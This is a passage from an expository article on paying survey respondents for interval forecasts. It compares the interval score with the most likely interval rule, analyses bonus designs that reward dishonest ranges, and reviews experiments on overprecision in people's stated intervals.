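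Interval widths from two studies of the same quantity are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same range and the same c. Another problem with a tight range is that respondents may take its limits as a hint about the answer.

### Risk aversion widens the interval

Because a miss pays nothing, risk-averse people accept a lower payment for a hit in return for a better chance of getting one.

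The proof above extends to risk-averse people with one extra step. Let u(p) be the value a person places on a payment of p, with u(0) = 0. Risk aversion means that u is concave, so each extra cent adds less value than the one before, and a 1% cut in the payment reduces its value by at most 1%. Widening the interval therefore reduces the payment's value by no larger a percentage for a risk-averse person than for a risk-neutral one, while the probability of being paid rises equally for both. If a risk-neutral person would gain by widening an interval with coverage below c, so would a risk-averse one.

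For example, a person with square-root utility values a bonus of (1 − w)^g at its square root, which halves the exponent, so when c is 1/2 they behave exactly like a risk-neutral person whose c is 2/3. With the belief in the running example, their best interval is 44.1 to 75.9, which is 31.7 wide and has about 95% coverage. A researcher who assumed risk neutrality would infer from that width a standard deviation of 10.8, when the true figure is 8.

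The guarantee fails for people who enjoy risk. If someone values payments by their square, this doubles the exponent, and they behave as if c were 1/3. If they also think all values are equally likely, their range will cover only a third of the probability instead of the guaranteed minimum of a half. Schlag and van der Weele accept this limitation because such people are a small minority in experiments.

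They also proved that when c is at least 1/2, a more risk-averse person never states a narrower interval than a less risk-averse person with the same belief. Under the same condition, a person never states a narrower interval when their belief becomes noisier, meaning that it is mixed with a uniform distribution. An unusually wide interval can therefore reflect either more uncertainty or more caution. Following the same person over time helps separate the two, because their attitude to risk is probably stable, so a change in width is more likely to reflect a change in belief.

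Evidence on how much risk attitudes matter in practice is mixed. Schlag and van der Weele report that Cettolin and Riedl found wider intervals among more risk-averse participants. Peeters and Wolk (2017), in *Eliciting interval beliefs*, used the rule with g set to 2 and found no significant link, although the average interval was wider than the risk-neutral optimum. That optimum is for someone who knows the process perfectly. Participants were still learning about it, so their intervals may have been wide because they were unsure. With 36 people in each of two conditions, the study could also have missed a modest effect of risk attitudes.

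Researchers can try to remove the effect by paying in chances of winning a prize, as Thaler did with the interval score. This is easier here because the payment is already a share between 0 and 1. For example, a correct interval 30 points wide on a 0 to 100 scale could earn a 70% chance of winning $10. The same doubts about such lotteries apply here.

### Lopsided beliefs and the midpoint

In the earlier example, a person predicts what percentage of a group cheated, and their best answer under the interval score is 6% to 56%. Under the most likely interval rule with c = 1/2, their best answer is 0% to 33%, which has a subjective coverage of 58%.

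The midpoint of that interval is about 17%, which doesn't match the person's median (25%), mean (33%, the upper bound) or most likely value (0%). Many researchers would still take it as the person's best guess. Schlag and van der Weele acknowledge that the midpoint has no special role in the theory, though they consider it a useful measure of location and list several experiments that used it that way. It works well if beliefs are roughly symmetric, but it can be quite far off for rare behaviour or anything else near the end of a scale.

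A person's best interval may not contain the mean of their beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody cheated and spreads the other 40% evenly over the whole scale. Their mean is 20%, but when c is 1/2 their best answer is an interval from 0 to 0. Its width of zero looks like complete certainty, although the person is only 60% sure. If beliefs are single-peaked and c is 1/2 or more, the rule guarantees that the best interval has at least 50% coverage, so it must contain the median.

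In *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019) show that, under mild conditions, no smooth scoring rule elicits an interval that has a fixed coverage and is centred on the person's best guess, whether that is the median or the mean. A researcher who wants a best guess should ask for it in a separate question.

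### Beliefs with two peaks

The proof of minimum coverage assumes that beliefs have one peak. But someone might think that a survey was run among either students or pensioners, whose answers would be very different. Suppose their belief has two equal bell-shaped peaks, at 20 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 4. An interval that covers both must be more than 60 points wide and so pays little. With c at 1/2, the person does better to pick one peak and state, say, 11.7 to 28.3. The subjective coverage is then only 48%, just below the supposed minimum, and the answer doesn't show that the person thinks 80 is as likely as 20.

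If the peaks are at 30 and 70, the person now does best with an interval about 51 points wide that covers both. Its coverage is 92%, but it includes values around 50, which the person considers very unlikely.

Schlag and van der Weele deal with this by letting people state several separate intervals and basing the payment on their combined width. For the peaks at 20 and 80, the best answer is 13.3 to 26.7 together with 73.3 to 86.7. The total width is 26.7 and the coverage is about 90%, the same as for the single-peaked predictor in the running example. The expected payment rises from 40 to 66 points. However, the question becomes more complicated, so it is probably worth asking only if the researcher has some reason to expect divided beliefs.

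### Caps, single bounds and subtracted widths

In the truncated version of the rule, an interval wider than c times the range pays nothing even if it is correct. If c is 1/2 and the scale runs from 0 to 100, the limit is 50 points. No risk-neutral person with a single-peaked belief would want a wider interval, so the limit affects only a few risk-averse people. The person with square-root utility in the running example prefers an interval well below the limit. If their standard deviation were 20 instead of 8, their preferred width would be 52.3 and the limit would reduce it to 50.

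Schlag and van der Weele proved that the truncated rule is efficient among rules that pay nothing for a miss, pay the same amount wherever the answer falls within a given interval, and guarantee the same minimum coverage. No other rule of this kind produces intervals that are never wider and sometimes narrower than the truncated rule's. The practical gain looks small, however, and a respondent who overlooks the cap could get nothing for a correct interval of 51 points.

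A researcher interested in only one end of the scale can fix the lower bound, for example at zero, and let people choose the upper one. Schlag and van der Weele propose this for measuring the risk of large losses, and say that the true value will have a probability of at least c of being at or below the chosen bound. This is true if the likelihood falls steadily from the fixed bound upwards, but not for every single-peaked belief. A person who gives a 10% chance to exactly 95 and spreads the other 90% evenly from 0 to 100 is a counterexample. With c at 1/2, their best upper bound is 50, but they think there is only a 45% chance that the true value is at or below it. The original proof requires that people can move the interval to the values they think most likely, and a fixed lower bound prevents this.

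Subtracting a charge for width can lead to paradoxical best intervals, though it might seem simpler than multiplying by a share. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) showed this for losses that add width and coverage in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*. Suppose a hit earns 100 points and the researcher deducts 2 points for each point of width, hit or miss. A predictor with a standard deviation of 8 should then state an interval about 21.6 points wide. For a predictor with a standard deviation of 20, no value is likely enough to justify the charge, so the best answer is a single number, which means the less certain person gives the more precise answer. Under the most likely interval rule with c at 1/2, the predictor with a standard deviation of 20 states an interval 41 points wide.

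### Why the rule cannot simply be made exact

Coverage can rise far above the minimum, and no hit-only rule always produces coverage of exactly c. Schlag and van der Weele prove this using beliefs with a spike of probability at one value and the rest spread evenly. For a suitable set of these beliefs, the truncated rule produces coverage of exactly c. Any rule that always produces c must do so for these beliefs too, so it must use the truncated rule's formula, up to a constant multiple, for every width below the cap. But when c is 1/2, that formula gives 90% coverage in the running example instead of the required 50%.

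Even rules that take account of how far the interval misses, such as the interval score, can't in general elicit the shortest interval with a chosen coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate the problem with an example that can be adapted to 50% intervals as follows:

- Ann gives half her probability to values from 0 to 20 and half to values from 40 to 100, spread evenly within each. Her shortest 50% interval is 0 to 20.
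- Ben spreads half his probability evenly from 0 to 40 and half evenly from 40 to 100. His shortest 50% interval is 0 to 40.
- Cat's belief is 99% Ann's and 1% Ben's. Values from 0 to 20 now have slightly less than half the probability, and she has to go all the way to 40 to make up the difference. Her shortest 50% interval is also 0 to 40.

Cat's expected payment for any report is 99% of Ann's plus 1% of Ben's. If the rule gives Ann a strictly higher expected payment for 0 to 20 than for 0 to 40, it does the same for Cat when the share of Ben's belief is small enough, because a small share changes expected payments only slightly. That share may have to be less than 1%. However small it is, Cat's honest answer is still 0 to 40, twice as wide as Ann's.

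Ann's belief is unusual because it has a gap in the middle. Brehmer and Gneiting proved the same impossibility for single-peaked beliefs about whole-number quantities, but left open the case of continuous beliefs that give some probability to every value. Fissler and colleagues independently reached a similar negative result for the shortest interval. The most likely interval rule avoids this difficulty because it doesn't fix the confidence level in advance. For a single-peaked belief, it elicits the shortest interval with some level of coverage, which depends on the person's belief and attitude to risk.

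### Choosing between the two rules

| Property | Interval score | Most likely interval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage for a risk-neutral person | Exactly the level requested | At least c, usually much more |
| Values in the best interval | Those between two quantiles, with equal tails | The most likely ones, if the belief has one peak |
| Payment for a miss | Falls with distance and can be negative | Always zero |
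| Limits of the scale | Not needed | Needed, and they affect the width |
| Main effect of risk aversion | A wider interval | A wider interval |

Brehmer and Gneiting prefer equal-tailed intervals because proper rules for them exist. They found that the interval score is essentially the only one of these rules that treats misses on both sides alike and is unaffected by adding a constant to every value. Their argument is strong for a study of calibration, because the researcher needs to know what confidence level people were aiming at.

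The most likely interval rule discourages very narrow intervals for much less money than the interval score. With a maximum bonus of $1 and c at 1/2, the best answer earns 31 cents more, on average, than the overly narrow 56 to 64. The interval score needed a starting sum of $20 to create a difference of 38 cents. The most likely interval rule therefore suits a survey with a small budget, provided that nobody later reads the answers as 50% intervals.

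## Formal analysis: bonus designs that reward something other than an honest interval

Many studies use simpler bonuses than the interval score or the most likely interval rule. A researcher can check what a bonus rewards by assuming a particular belief and working out which report would earn the most on average. For several popular designs, that report shows little or nothing about how uncertain the person is.

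### Fixed bonuses for a hit or a close guess

A fixed bonus for any range that contains the group's average rewards people for giving the whole scale as their range, however sure or unsure they are of the answer.

Suppose the researcher adds a maximum width of 10 points. A narrower range doesn't earn a larger bonus, so everyone should give the 10-point range most likely to contain the average. This is the same task as guessing a single number to within 5 points. Brehmer and Gneiting note that an interval of fixed length describes the location of a belief but not its spread. The predictor in the running example should guess 60 and has a 47% chance of winning. A predictor with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 8 has a 99% chance of winning but should also guess 60, so the researcher sees the same answer from both.

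These bonuses do have one advantage: as with any interval of fixed width, risk aversion can't distort the guess.

If a belief is lopsided, though, the best guess depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses. The person in the earlier example thinks the percentage of cheaters in a group is probably near zero but could be much higher. With a tolerance of 5 points, their best guess is 5%, because the most likely window runs from 0% to 10%. With a tolerance of 10 points, their best guess rises to 10%, even though their belief hasn't changed.

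Percentage tolerances cause a smaller problem. The step-count survey described earlier rewarded guesses within 5% of the true value, a margin that widens as the true value rises. A person whose belief is centred on 6,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 800, has the best chance of earning the reward by guessing about 6,090.

### Bonuses for a target hit rate

Some researchers who want 90% intervals consider paying for a 90% hit rate, for example by offering a bonus to anyone whose intervals contain the true value on exactly nine of ten questions. A perfectly calibrated person who gives honest 90% intervals has a 39% chance of earning this bonus, while someone who answers "0 to 100" nine times and "0 to 0" once is almost certain to earn it.

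The bonus fails because it depends only on the total number of hits, so people can choose in advance which questions to miss. Rewarding a small total width as well doesn't fix this. Suppose a respondent's beliefs have a standard deviation of 2 points for nine of the averages and 20 for the tenth. Honest 90% intervals would have a total width of 125 points and an expected nine hits. The respondent can expect the same number of hits with a total width of 92 points by widening the nine easy intervals to 97% coverage and narrowing the hard one to 27%. The interval for the tenth average, which they know least about, is then 14 points wide instead of 66.

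A bonus can also pay people for knowing how often they are right. *Betting on own knowledge* (Blavatskyy, 2008) describes an experiment by Cesarini and colleagues that did this. Participants gave 90% intervals for ten general knowledge questions, then judged whether each interval contained the right answer, and earned about $6 for each correct judgement. A calibrated person who says "yes" every time expects to earn $54, while someone who gives extremely wide ranges and says "yes" every time earns $60. One participant anticipated the later questions and gave nine extremely wide ranges and a single number for the tenth, which also produced the requested 90% hit rate.

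Blavatskyy argues that people can exploit the payment rule if they know it, and that keeping it secret doesn't solve the problem, because they then have no financial reason to state honest intervals. This is right about incentives, but secrecy also removes the reason to cheat, so the intervals are no worse than unpaid ones as long as nobody guesses the rule.

Blavatskyy's alternative is a choice between two bets. People answer several multiple-choice questions, then choose whether to bet on one of their own answers, drawn at random, or take a lottery. They can also say that they don't mind which they get. Both options have the same chance of winning, but people don't know this. Of 48 students in Zurich, 31 preferred the lottery, which suggests underconfidence, 14 bet on their own answers and 3 were indifferent. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that people overstate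 beliefs about themselves by 18% because they like to feel in control. A liking for control would make people more likely to bet on their own answers, so it can't explain the Zurich students' preference for the lottery. This method doesn't work for ranges, because anyone who states the whole scale for every question raises both chances of winning to 100%.

### A prize for the narrowest correct interval

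A researcher with one prize might give it to whoever states the narrowest correct interval. Suppose ten people share the belief in the running example and all state their honest 90% interval, 46.8 to 73.2. If they split the prize when they tie, each can expect 9% of it. If one of them trims their interval slightly and the others don't, that person will win the whole prize almost 90% of the time.

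The others have the same reason to narrow their intervals, and the undercutting continues until the intervals reach 50% coverage, at 54.6 to 65.4. If the others go narrower than that, they will miss more often than not, and a person does best by stating 0 to 100 and collecting the prize whenever the others miss. No shared interval is stable, because each person gains by stating a different one from the rest. A person's best interval depends on what their rivals state as much as on their own belief about the average.

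In a large group whose guesses differ, the winning interval will usually be very narrow. If 100 rivals each state an interval 1 point wide, spread around 60 in proportion to the probabilities in the same belief, about five of the intervals will contain a true average of 60. To beat those five rivals, a predictor has to state an interval less than 1 point wide.

Theorists have studied this problem mainly for forecasts of yes-or-no events. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly,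 the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports slightly more than 90%, they win if the event happens, so they now think they have an 80% chance of winning.

Real contestants do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. He modelled both the game results and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that such exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A prize for narrow intervals would have a similar effect, which a researcher could easily mistake for overprecision.

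Limiting the number of prizes can turn even a fixed bonus into a contest. The step-count survey had at most 24 winners. If 240 people qualify, each has a one in ten chance of winning, but if 20 qualify, they all win. Someone who expects most people to guess about 6,000 might therefore do better with a less popular number, since fewer people would qualify alongside them if it were correct.

### Contests that keep honesty profitable

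Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, found a way to reward people for doing better than others without encouraging exaggeration. Each forecaster receives their own score under a proper rule minus the average score of everyone else. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so the report that maximises their own score also maximises the difference.

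Witkowski and colleagues use this idea to award a single prize by lottery. With n contestants and scores between 0 and 1, each person's chance of winning is:

- (1 + own score − average score of the others)/n

These chances always add up to 1, and people maximise their own by reporting honestly. The lottery is necessary because, for yes-or-no events, no contest that picks its winner without chance can make honesty strictly the best policy. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while forecasters can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as honest ones.

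The same formula works for intervals, but the incentive can be very weak. Suppose ten people compete for $10 and the researcher rescales the interval score to run from 0 to 1. Stating the honest 90% interval instead of the much too narrow 56 to 64 raises the predictor's chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points, worth 2 cents. If the researcher instead scores with the most likely interval rule, with c at 1/2, stating the best interval raises the chance by 3.1 points, worth 31 cents.

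Ordinary contests may be justified if the researcher only wants an accurate forecast from the group. Witkowski and colleagues cite work by Lichtendahl and others in which, under one standard model, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports. In any case, a study of people's uncertainty needs their actual beliefs.

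### Cash for every question, one random question or lottery tickets

Paying cash for every question lets people spread their risk. Suppose a respondent has to predict two averages from the previous section's survey of either students or pensioners. Either both will be near 20 or both will be near 80. A risk-averse person can answer low on one question and high on the other, and be almost certain of exactly one bonus. Their answers contradict each other even though their belief is consistent.

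Paying for one question drawn at random removes this reason to spread the risk, because only one answer will count. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy showed that random selection is the only way to keep choices honest under a broad range of preferences, if the researcher fixes the tasks in advance. But random selection doesn't remove risk aversion within a question, so a person who widens an interval to avoid missing out will still do so, because that question might be the one that pays.

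Smaller payments do not reliably remove the distortion either. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, analysed proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events and found that smaller payments can reduce the distortion, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on how a person's risk aversion changes with the amount at stake. The predictor with square-root utility from the previous section would state 44.1 to 75.9 whether the maximum bonus was $1 or $100.

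Lottery tickets, which Thaler used with the interval score, deal with the problem more directly. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, convert a loss into a chance of winning a fixed prize:

- The person states a report, such as an interval, and the researcher calculates the loss once the true value is known.
- A computer draws a random number between 0 and the largest possible loss, with every value equally likely.
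- The person wins the prize if the loss is smaller than the random number.

The chance of winning the larger prize is 1 minus the loss divided by the largest possible loss. The report with the lowest expected loss therefore gives the best chance of winning, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Hossain and Okui prove this for reports with any number of parts, so the result covers intervals, which have two bounds. The proof doesn't require people to follow standard expected utility theory, as long as they hold definite probabilities and prefer a better chance of the larger prize.

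For 90% intervals on a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible interval score is 2,000. If our predictor states 46.8 to 73.2 and the true average is 65, the loss is 26.3 and the chance of winning is 98.7%. A researcher might draw the random number from 0 to 100 instead to make the incentive stronger, but any loss above 100 would then count as 100. Hossain and Okui show that such a limit can be harmless when people guess a mean under a squared-error loss and their beliefs are symmetric. With intervals, however, the best interval keeps the right centre but its coverage falls to 85%, as it did when cash payments had a floor at zero.

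Later experiments tested whether people respond to lottery tickets this way. Even in theory, the method fails if the person has another stake in the outcome.

### When another payment depends on the same average

Suppose a participant in a group game earns 5 points for every point of the group's average, plus a bonus if their interval contains that average. When the average is low, they earn little from the game, so the bonus is worth more to them. A risk-averse participant should therefore shift their interval downwards to insure against a low average.

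For constant risk aversion and a bell-shaped belief, the size of the shift under any bonus that pays only for hits is:

- risk aversion × other payment per point × variance of the belief

The predictor in the discussion of the interval score who would give up 12 points to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 50 has a risk aversion of 0.01. With a standard deviation of 8, this predictor's interval shifts by 0.01 × 5 × 64 = 3.2 points. The other payment doesn't affect the width, so the researcher sees what looks like a slightly pessimistic belief. With a standard deviation of 16, the shift would be 12.8 points, because people who know less about the average have more reason to insure themselves.

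Armantier and Treich prove a similar result for probabilities. If a risk-averse person receives a bonus when an event occurs, they should report a lower probability for it. Letting people bet on the event can be even worse. If a successful bet wins k times the amount staked, the best-paying report is 1/(1 + k) for a whole range of beliefs, or 50% for an even-money bet. Within this range, people who think the event is more likely bet more but report the same probability.

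To test whether people behave this way, Armantier and Treich ran an experiment with 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants reported their beliefs about dice rolls, so the researchers knew the true probabilities. Those who would receive a bonus if the event occurred reported significantly lower probabilities. Among those who could bet on the event, larger bets were associated with more distorted reports. The distortions were generally in the direction the theory predicted, but not always of the predicted size.

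Opportunities to hedge are harder to spot in most games than in a bet on dice. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) found that hedging was not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent. When it was, many participants hedged, and some also changed their play because they expected others to hedge. A simple precaution is to pay for either the game or the prediction, chosen at random, so that participants can't use one to insure against a loss in the other. This doesn't help when the stake lies outside the study, as when an employee whose annual bonus depends on average staff satisfaction is asked to predict it.

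### Paying for confidence without changing the guess

Even if people can't hedge, a payment for one answer can distort another. In one well-known experimental design, participants do arithmetic and earn money only if they have the highest score in a group of four. They also earn a bonus for correctly guessing their own rank. Pęski and Stewart point out that someone who doesn't expect to win can do badly on purpose, guess that they came last and collect the bonus.

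The analysis shows that a question is safe if its answer doesn't depend on what the person did in the main task and the researcher pays for only one of the two tasks, chosen at random. Most questions that ask people to predict a large group's average meet the first condition.

Honest answers about confidence are harder to reward. Suppose people guess a number and earn more the closer they are, under a proper rule such as a squared-error penalty. The researcher then asks how likely the guess is to be within 5 points. Pęski and Stewart prove that any payment scheme under which an honest answer to this question pays best will also distort some people's guesses. For example, someone with a lopsided belief could move their guess from the mean towards the most likely values, so that they can be more confident of being within 5 points.

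They recommend asking instead about expected regret, which is how much the person expects to lose by not knowing the right answer. If people lose a point for every point their guess is off, the natural question is "By how many points do you expect to miss?" The predictor in the running example should say about 6.4. If the belief is bell-shaped, the researcher can work out from this that its standard deviation is 8.

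A researcher can use the same theory to improve the fixed bonus for a close guess. If people earn a bonus for being within 5 points, the researcher can also pay them for stating how likely they are to be within 5 points. This doesn't change which guess is best, because the same guess maximises both expected payments. To set the second payment, a computer draws a random chance between 0% and 100%. If it is higher than the probability the person stated, they win a prize with that chance. Otherwise, they win if their guess is within 5 points. Overstating their probability could leave them relying on their guess when the random chance was better, and understating it could do the reverse. Our predictor should say 47% and the more certain one 99%, so the researcher can now tell them apart.

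Applying this payment directly to the most likely interval rule would distort people's intervals. If a coin toss decides whether our predictor is paid for the interval or for stating their chance of a hit, with equal prizes, the best interval grows from 26.7 to 33.1 points. This is because a wider interval makes a hit more certain, which raises the expected payment for stating that chance. The researcher can avoid this by instead asking people what share of the maximum bonus they expect to earn, since the best interval already maximises that share. Our predictor should answer 66.3%. A hit pays 73.3% of the maximum, so the researcher can divide 66.3 by 73.3 to get the predictor's subjective coverage of 90.5%.

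### What each design rewards

| Design | Best-paying report | What a researcher can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus for any hit | The whole scale | Nothing about the belief |
| Fixed bonus for a guess within a set distance | The centre of the likeliest window of that size | Roughly where the belief lies, but not how uncertain it is |
| Bonus for nine hits in ten | Nine whole scales and one certain miss | Nothing about the beliefs |
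| Bonus for judging one's own hits | The whole scale every time | Nothing about the beliefs |
| Prize for the narrowest correct interval | Slightly narrower than the rivals' interval, or the whole scale if they will probably miss | A mixture of the belief and expectations about rivals |
| Lottery tickets based on the full interval score | The honest interval, whatever the attitude to risk | The two requested quantiles, if the person has no other stake |
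| Bonus for a hit when other income rises with the average | An interval shifted downwards, if the person is risk-averse | A mixture of belief and insurance |
| Fixed bonus for a close guess, plus payment for stating the chance of winning it | The centre of the likeliest window and an honest probability | Location and, if the shape of the belief is known, uncertainty |

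## Experiments without payment: how wide people make their intervals when simply asked

Most researchers who study intervals have not used any of these payment rules. They ask for a range, pay a flat fee or nothing, and count how many ranges contain the right answer. They usually ask about facts, such as the weight of a Boeing 787 or the year of Mozart's birth.

### Ninety per cent intervals that miss half the time

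In the post behind the LessWrong discussion described earlier, Dorst and Mandelkern write that people's 90% intervals usually contain the true answer only 40% to 60% of the time, and that people almost never make their intervals too wide. If people's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval that contains the true answer half the time is only about 41% as wide as it should be.

Alpert and Raiffa showed in well-known early experiments that people make their intervals too narrow. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports that participants gave quantiles, also called fractiles, directly, such as a lower and an upper quartile. The intervals contained the correct answer so rarely that Alpert and Raiffa implored people, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"

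Trivia may exaggerate the problem, because question writers tend to like surprising answers. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments that asked mostly about percentages of survey respondents, which are group averages if each "yes" counts as 100 and each "no" as 0. The final analysis included 550 people, who each answered 18 questions. Six were trivia, such as the percentage of an adult's bones that are in the head, and twelve were about survey respondents, such as the percentage who had petted a cat in the last three days. For each question, participants gave a best estimate, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that this range contained the truth.

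The ranges for the survey questions were wide, averaging 41 to 47 points, and people were about 74% confident in their ranges overall. To convert every range to 80% confidence, Mandel and colleagues multiplied the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80 and divided it by the person's stated confidence. The resulting intervals contained the true answer 62% to 67% of the time. The figure was 57% to 63% for trivia and 59% to 72% for questions about respondents' behaviour, so overprecision also affects predictions about groups, though perhaps less severely.

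The conversion formula accounts for a little of the shortfall. For a bell-shaped belief, going from 74% to 80% coverage requires an interval about 14% wider, but the formula adds only 8%. After conversion, a perfectly calibrated person with 74% confidence would therefore have a hit rate of about 78%.

Many participants had trouble with the task. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or contradictory, for instance because the best estimate lay outside the person's own bounds. When Mandel and colleagues moved the task to the start of the survey and added reminders, the share of usable sets rose to 89%. The people they excluded for incoherent answers had lower scores on a short reasoning test, so the remaining sample was probably better at the task than the general public.

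### Widths that barely respond to the requested confidence

In one experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people's 99% intervals were about as wide as their 75% intervals, and the difference was not statistically significant. By contrast, the predictor in the running example should give a 75% interval 18 points wide and a 99% interval 41 points wide.

Budescu and Du (2007), whose results Mandel and colleagues summarise, found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. This pattern makes more sense if people give much the same range whatever level the researcher requests than if overconfidence alone is the cause. If people believed their errors were half as large as they really are, their 90% intervals would contain the truth 59% of the time and their 50% intervals 26% of the time, so both would be too narrow.

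People also seem to doubt their own intervals. In another experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern describe, participants gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were correct. Anyone who had followed the instructions should have said nine, but the average answer was six. Perhaps people didn't understand what a 90% interval was, or became more realistic when they thought about all ten together.

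Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, found that interval widths also poorly predict whether people will bet on their estimates. American football fans predicted how many points a team would score, then decided whether to bet 20 cents on being within 5 points. The width of a fan's 90% interval had almost no correlation with the decision to bet (−0.05), while the fan's stated probability of being within 5 points had a correlation of about 0.28.

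### Do people overrate what they know?

The traditional explanation for overprecision is that people think they know more than they do. Soll, Palley and colleagues tested this in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023) with 594 online participants, who used sliders to show how likely they thought different ranges were for, for example, the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in an American city. The experiment was not strictly unpaid, because participants earned a bonus for accuracy, averaging 55 cents, under a formula they did not see. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average.

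Half of the participants also learned the true median for the city, which made their distributions more accurate but no narrower. Soll and colleagues measured concentration on a scale from 0 (equal probability in every category) to 1 (all the probability in one category). The average was 0.437 without the median and 0.433 with it. The real distributions averaged about 0.40, so participants had a fairly good idea of how much individuals differ. To be well calibrated, they should also have allowed for their own uncertainty about the city, which would have lowered the averages to about 0.21 without the median and 0.27 with it.

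Soll and colleagues conclude that people are aware of gaps in their knowledge but don't know how to include them in a distribution. This matters for predicting a group's average, because the only uncertainty a person has to express is the kind that comes from such gaps, which these participants left out.

People could also make their intervals too narrow without overrating their knowledge. Winman and colleagues propose that people process what they remember without bias but treat a small sample as the whole population. Suppose someone remembers four values of a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution and calculates a 90% interval from their mean and standard deviation. On average, the interval will contain a new value only about 71% of the time, because small samples tend to understate the spread and their mean differs slightly from the true mean.

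The same person would do better if a researcher named a range and asked for the probability that the value was inside it. They could answer with the share of remembered values that fall in that range, which is correct on average. In a simulation of the model, stated intervals were extremely overprecise, but probability judgements showed almost no overprecision.

### Accuracy against informativeness

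A different explanation is that people give up some accuracy to be informative. Yaniv and Foster examined this trade-off in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), using three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argued that researchers should consider how recipients will use judgements, as well as how often the judgements are right.

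Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence, although they were free to be vaguer. People could avoid this by answering "don't know" when that was an option. A survey without that option may therefore collect narrow ranges from people who have little confidence in them. If the survey does offer it, however, the researcher learns nothing about what the people who choose it expect.

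Dorst and Mandelkern use the trade-off to explain why the form of the question matters. Suppose a researcher asks what range the population of the United Kingdom falls in, and the possible answers are ten bands of 10 million. "60 to 80 million" rules out eight bands, while "50 to 100 million" rules out only five, so a person who wants to be informative will narrow the range. The question "How confident are you that the population is at least 60 million?" creates no such pressure, because "95%" is no more specific than "50%".

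The most likely interval rule has a similar trade-off, but ordinary conversation would have to favour narrow answers much more strongly than the rule does to produce the widths people give. The predictor in the running example would do best with a 50% interval only if the exponent g were about 7 instead of 1. A correct range covering a fifth of the scale would then be worth only a fifth as much as a correct single number.

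Quillien and colleagues (2025) suggest that a guess can convey information about a person's whole probability distribution, so someone who says "Germany will win" tells the listener about more than Germany's chances. If people use ranges the same way, to show roughly where their belief is concentrated, a low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean they made a mistake.

The earlier objection that people could widen the range when asked for 90% still applies. One commenter on the post argued that falling short of 90% would be irrational for people who understood the term, could do the task and would earn more by being well calibrated.

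Dorst replied that most of the experiments do not meet the last condition. Participants lose nothing by missing, so they have little reason to override a habit that works well elsewhere. Dorst compares this to the Stroop task, where people have to name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. If the word "red" appears in black ink, they may say "red" because reading is automatic, but this error doesn't show that reading automatically is a bad habit. Dorst concedes that a suitable payment for honest 90% intervals should make a difference, and that people who failed to respond to it would be making a mistake in that setting.

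Hu and Simmons's results suggest that informativeness can't be the whole explanation. They asked people to state the probability that their prediction was close to the truth, which should remove the pressure to be precise. The football fans put their chance of being within 5 points at 60.5% on average, but only 37.7% of their predictions were that close. The gap may be even larger when people predict percentages of survey respondents. In one study, only 16.7% of these predictions were within 5 percentage points of the truth, while people in two similar studies put their chances of being that close at 47% and 50%.

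Dorst and Mandelkern acknowledge that people overestimate their accuracy on hard questions even when they state probabilities. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right, in that people overrate what they know about difficult subjects and asking them for a range makes the problem worse.

### Asking for one bound at a time

A small change in wording can greatly affect how often people's intervals contain the truth. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. They asked others for one number that they were 90% sure was below the answer and another that they were 90% sure was above it. The separate bounds leave 10% in each tail, so the two requests should produce the same interval. According to the figures Dorst and Mandelkern report, the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%.

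Soll and Klayman suggest that people search their memory twice when they consider the bounds separately, and so find more varied evidence. An experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) supports this idea. One group gave both bounds, a second gave only the lower bound, and a third gave only the upper. The bounds from the second and third groups were further apart than those from the first. People may also feel less need to be informative when they give a single bound, since it doesn't look like an attempt to pin down the answer.

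If errors are bell-shaped, the single ranges in Soll and Klayman's comparison were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and the ranges made from separate bounds about 62%. To correct the widths afterwards, a researcher would have to multiply the single ranges by 2.5 and the others by 1.6. This fits the psychologist Jon Baron's view, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, that no mathematical fix will work consistently, though some psychological ones might help a lot.

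### Letting people rate their own interval

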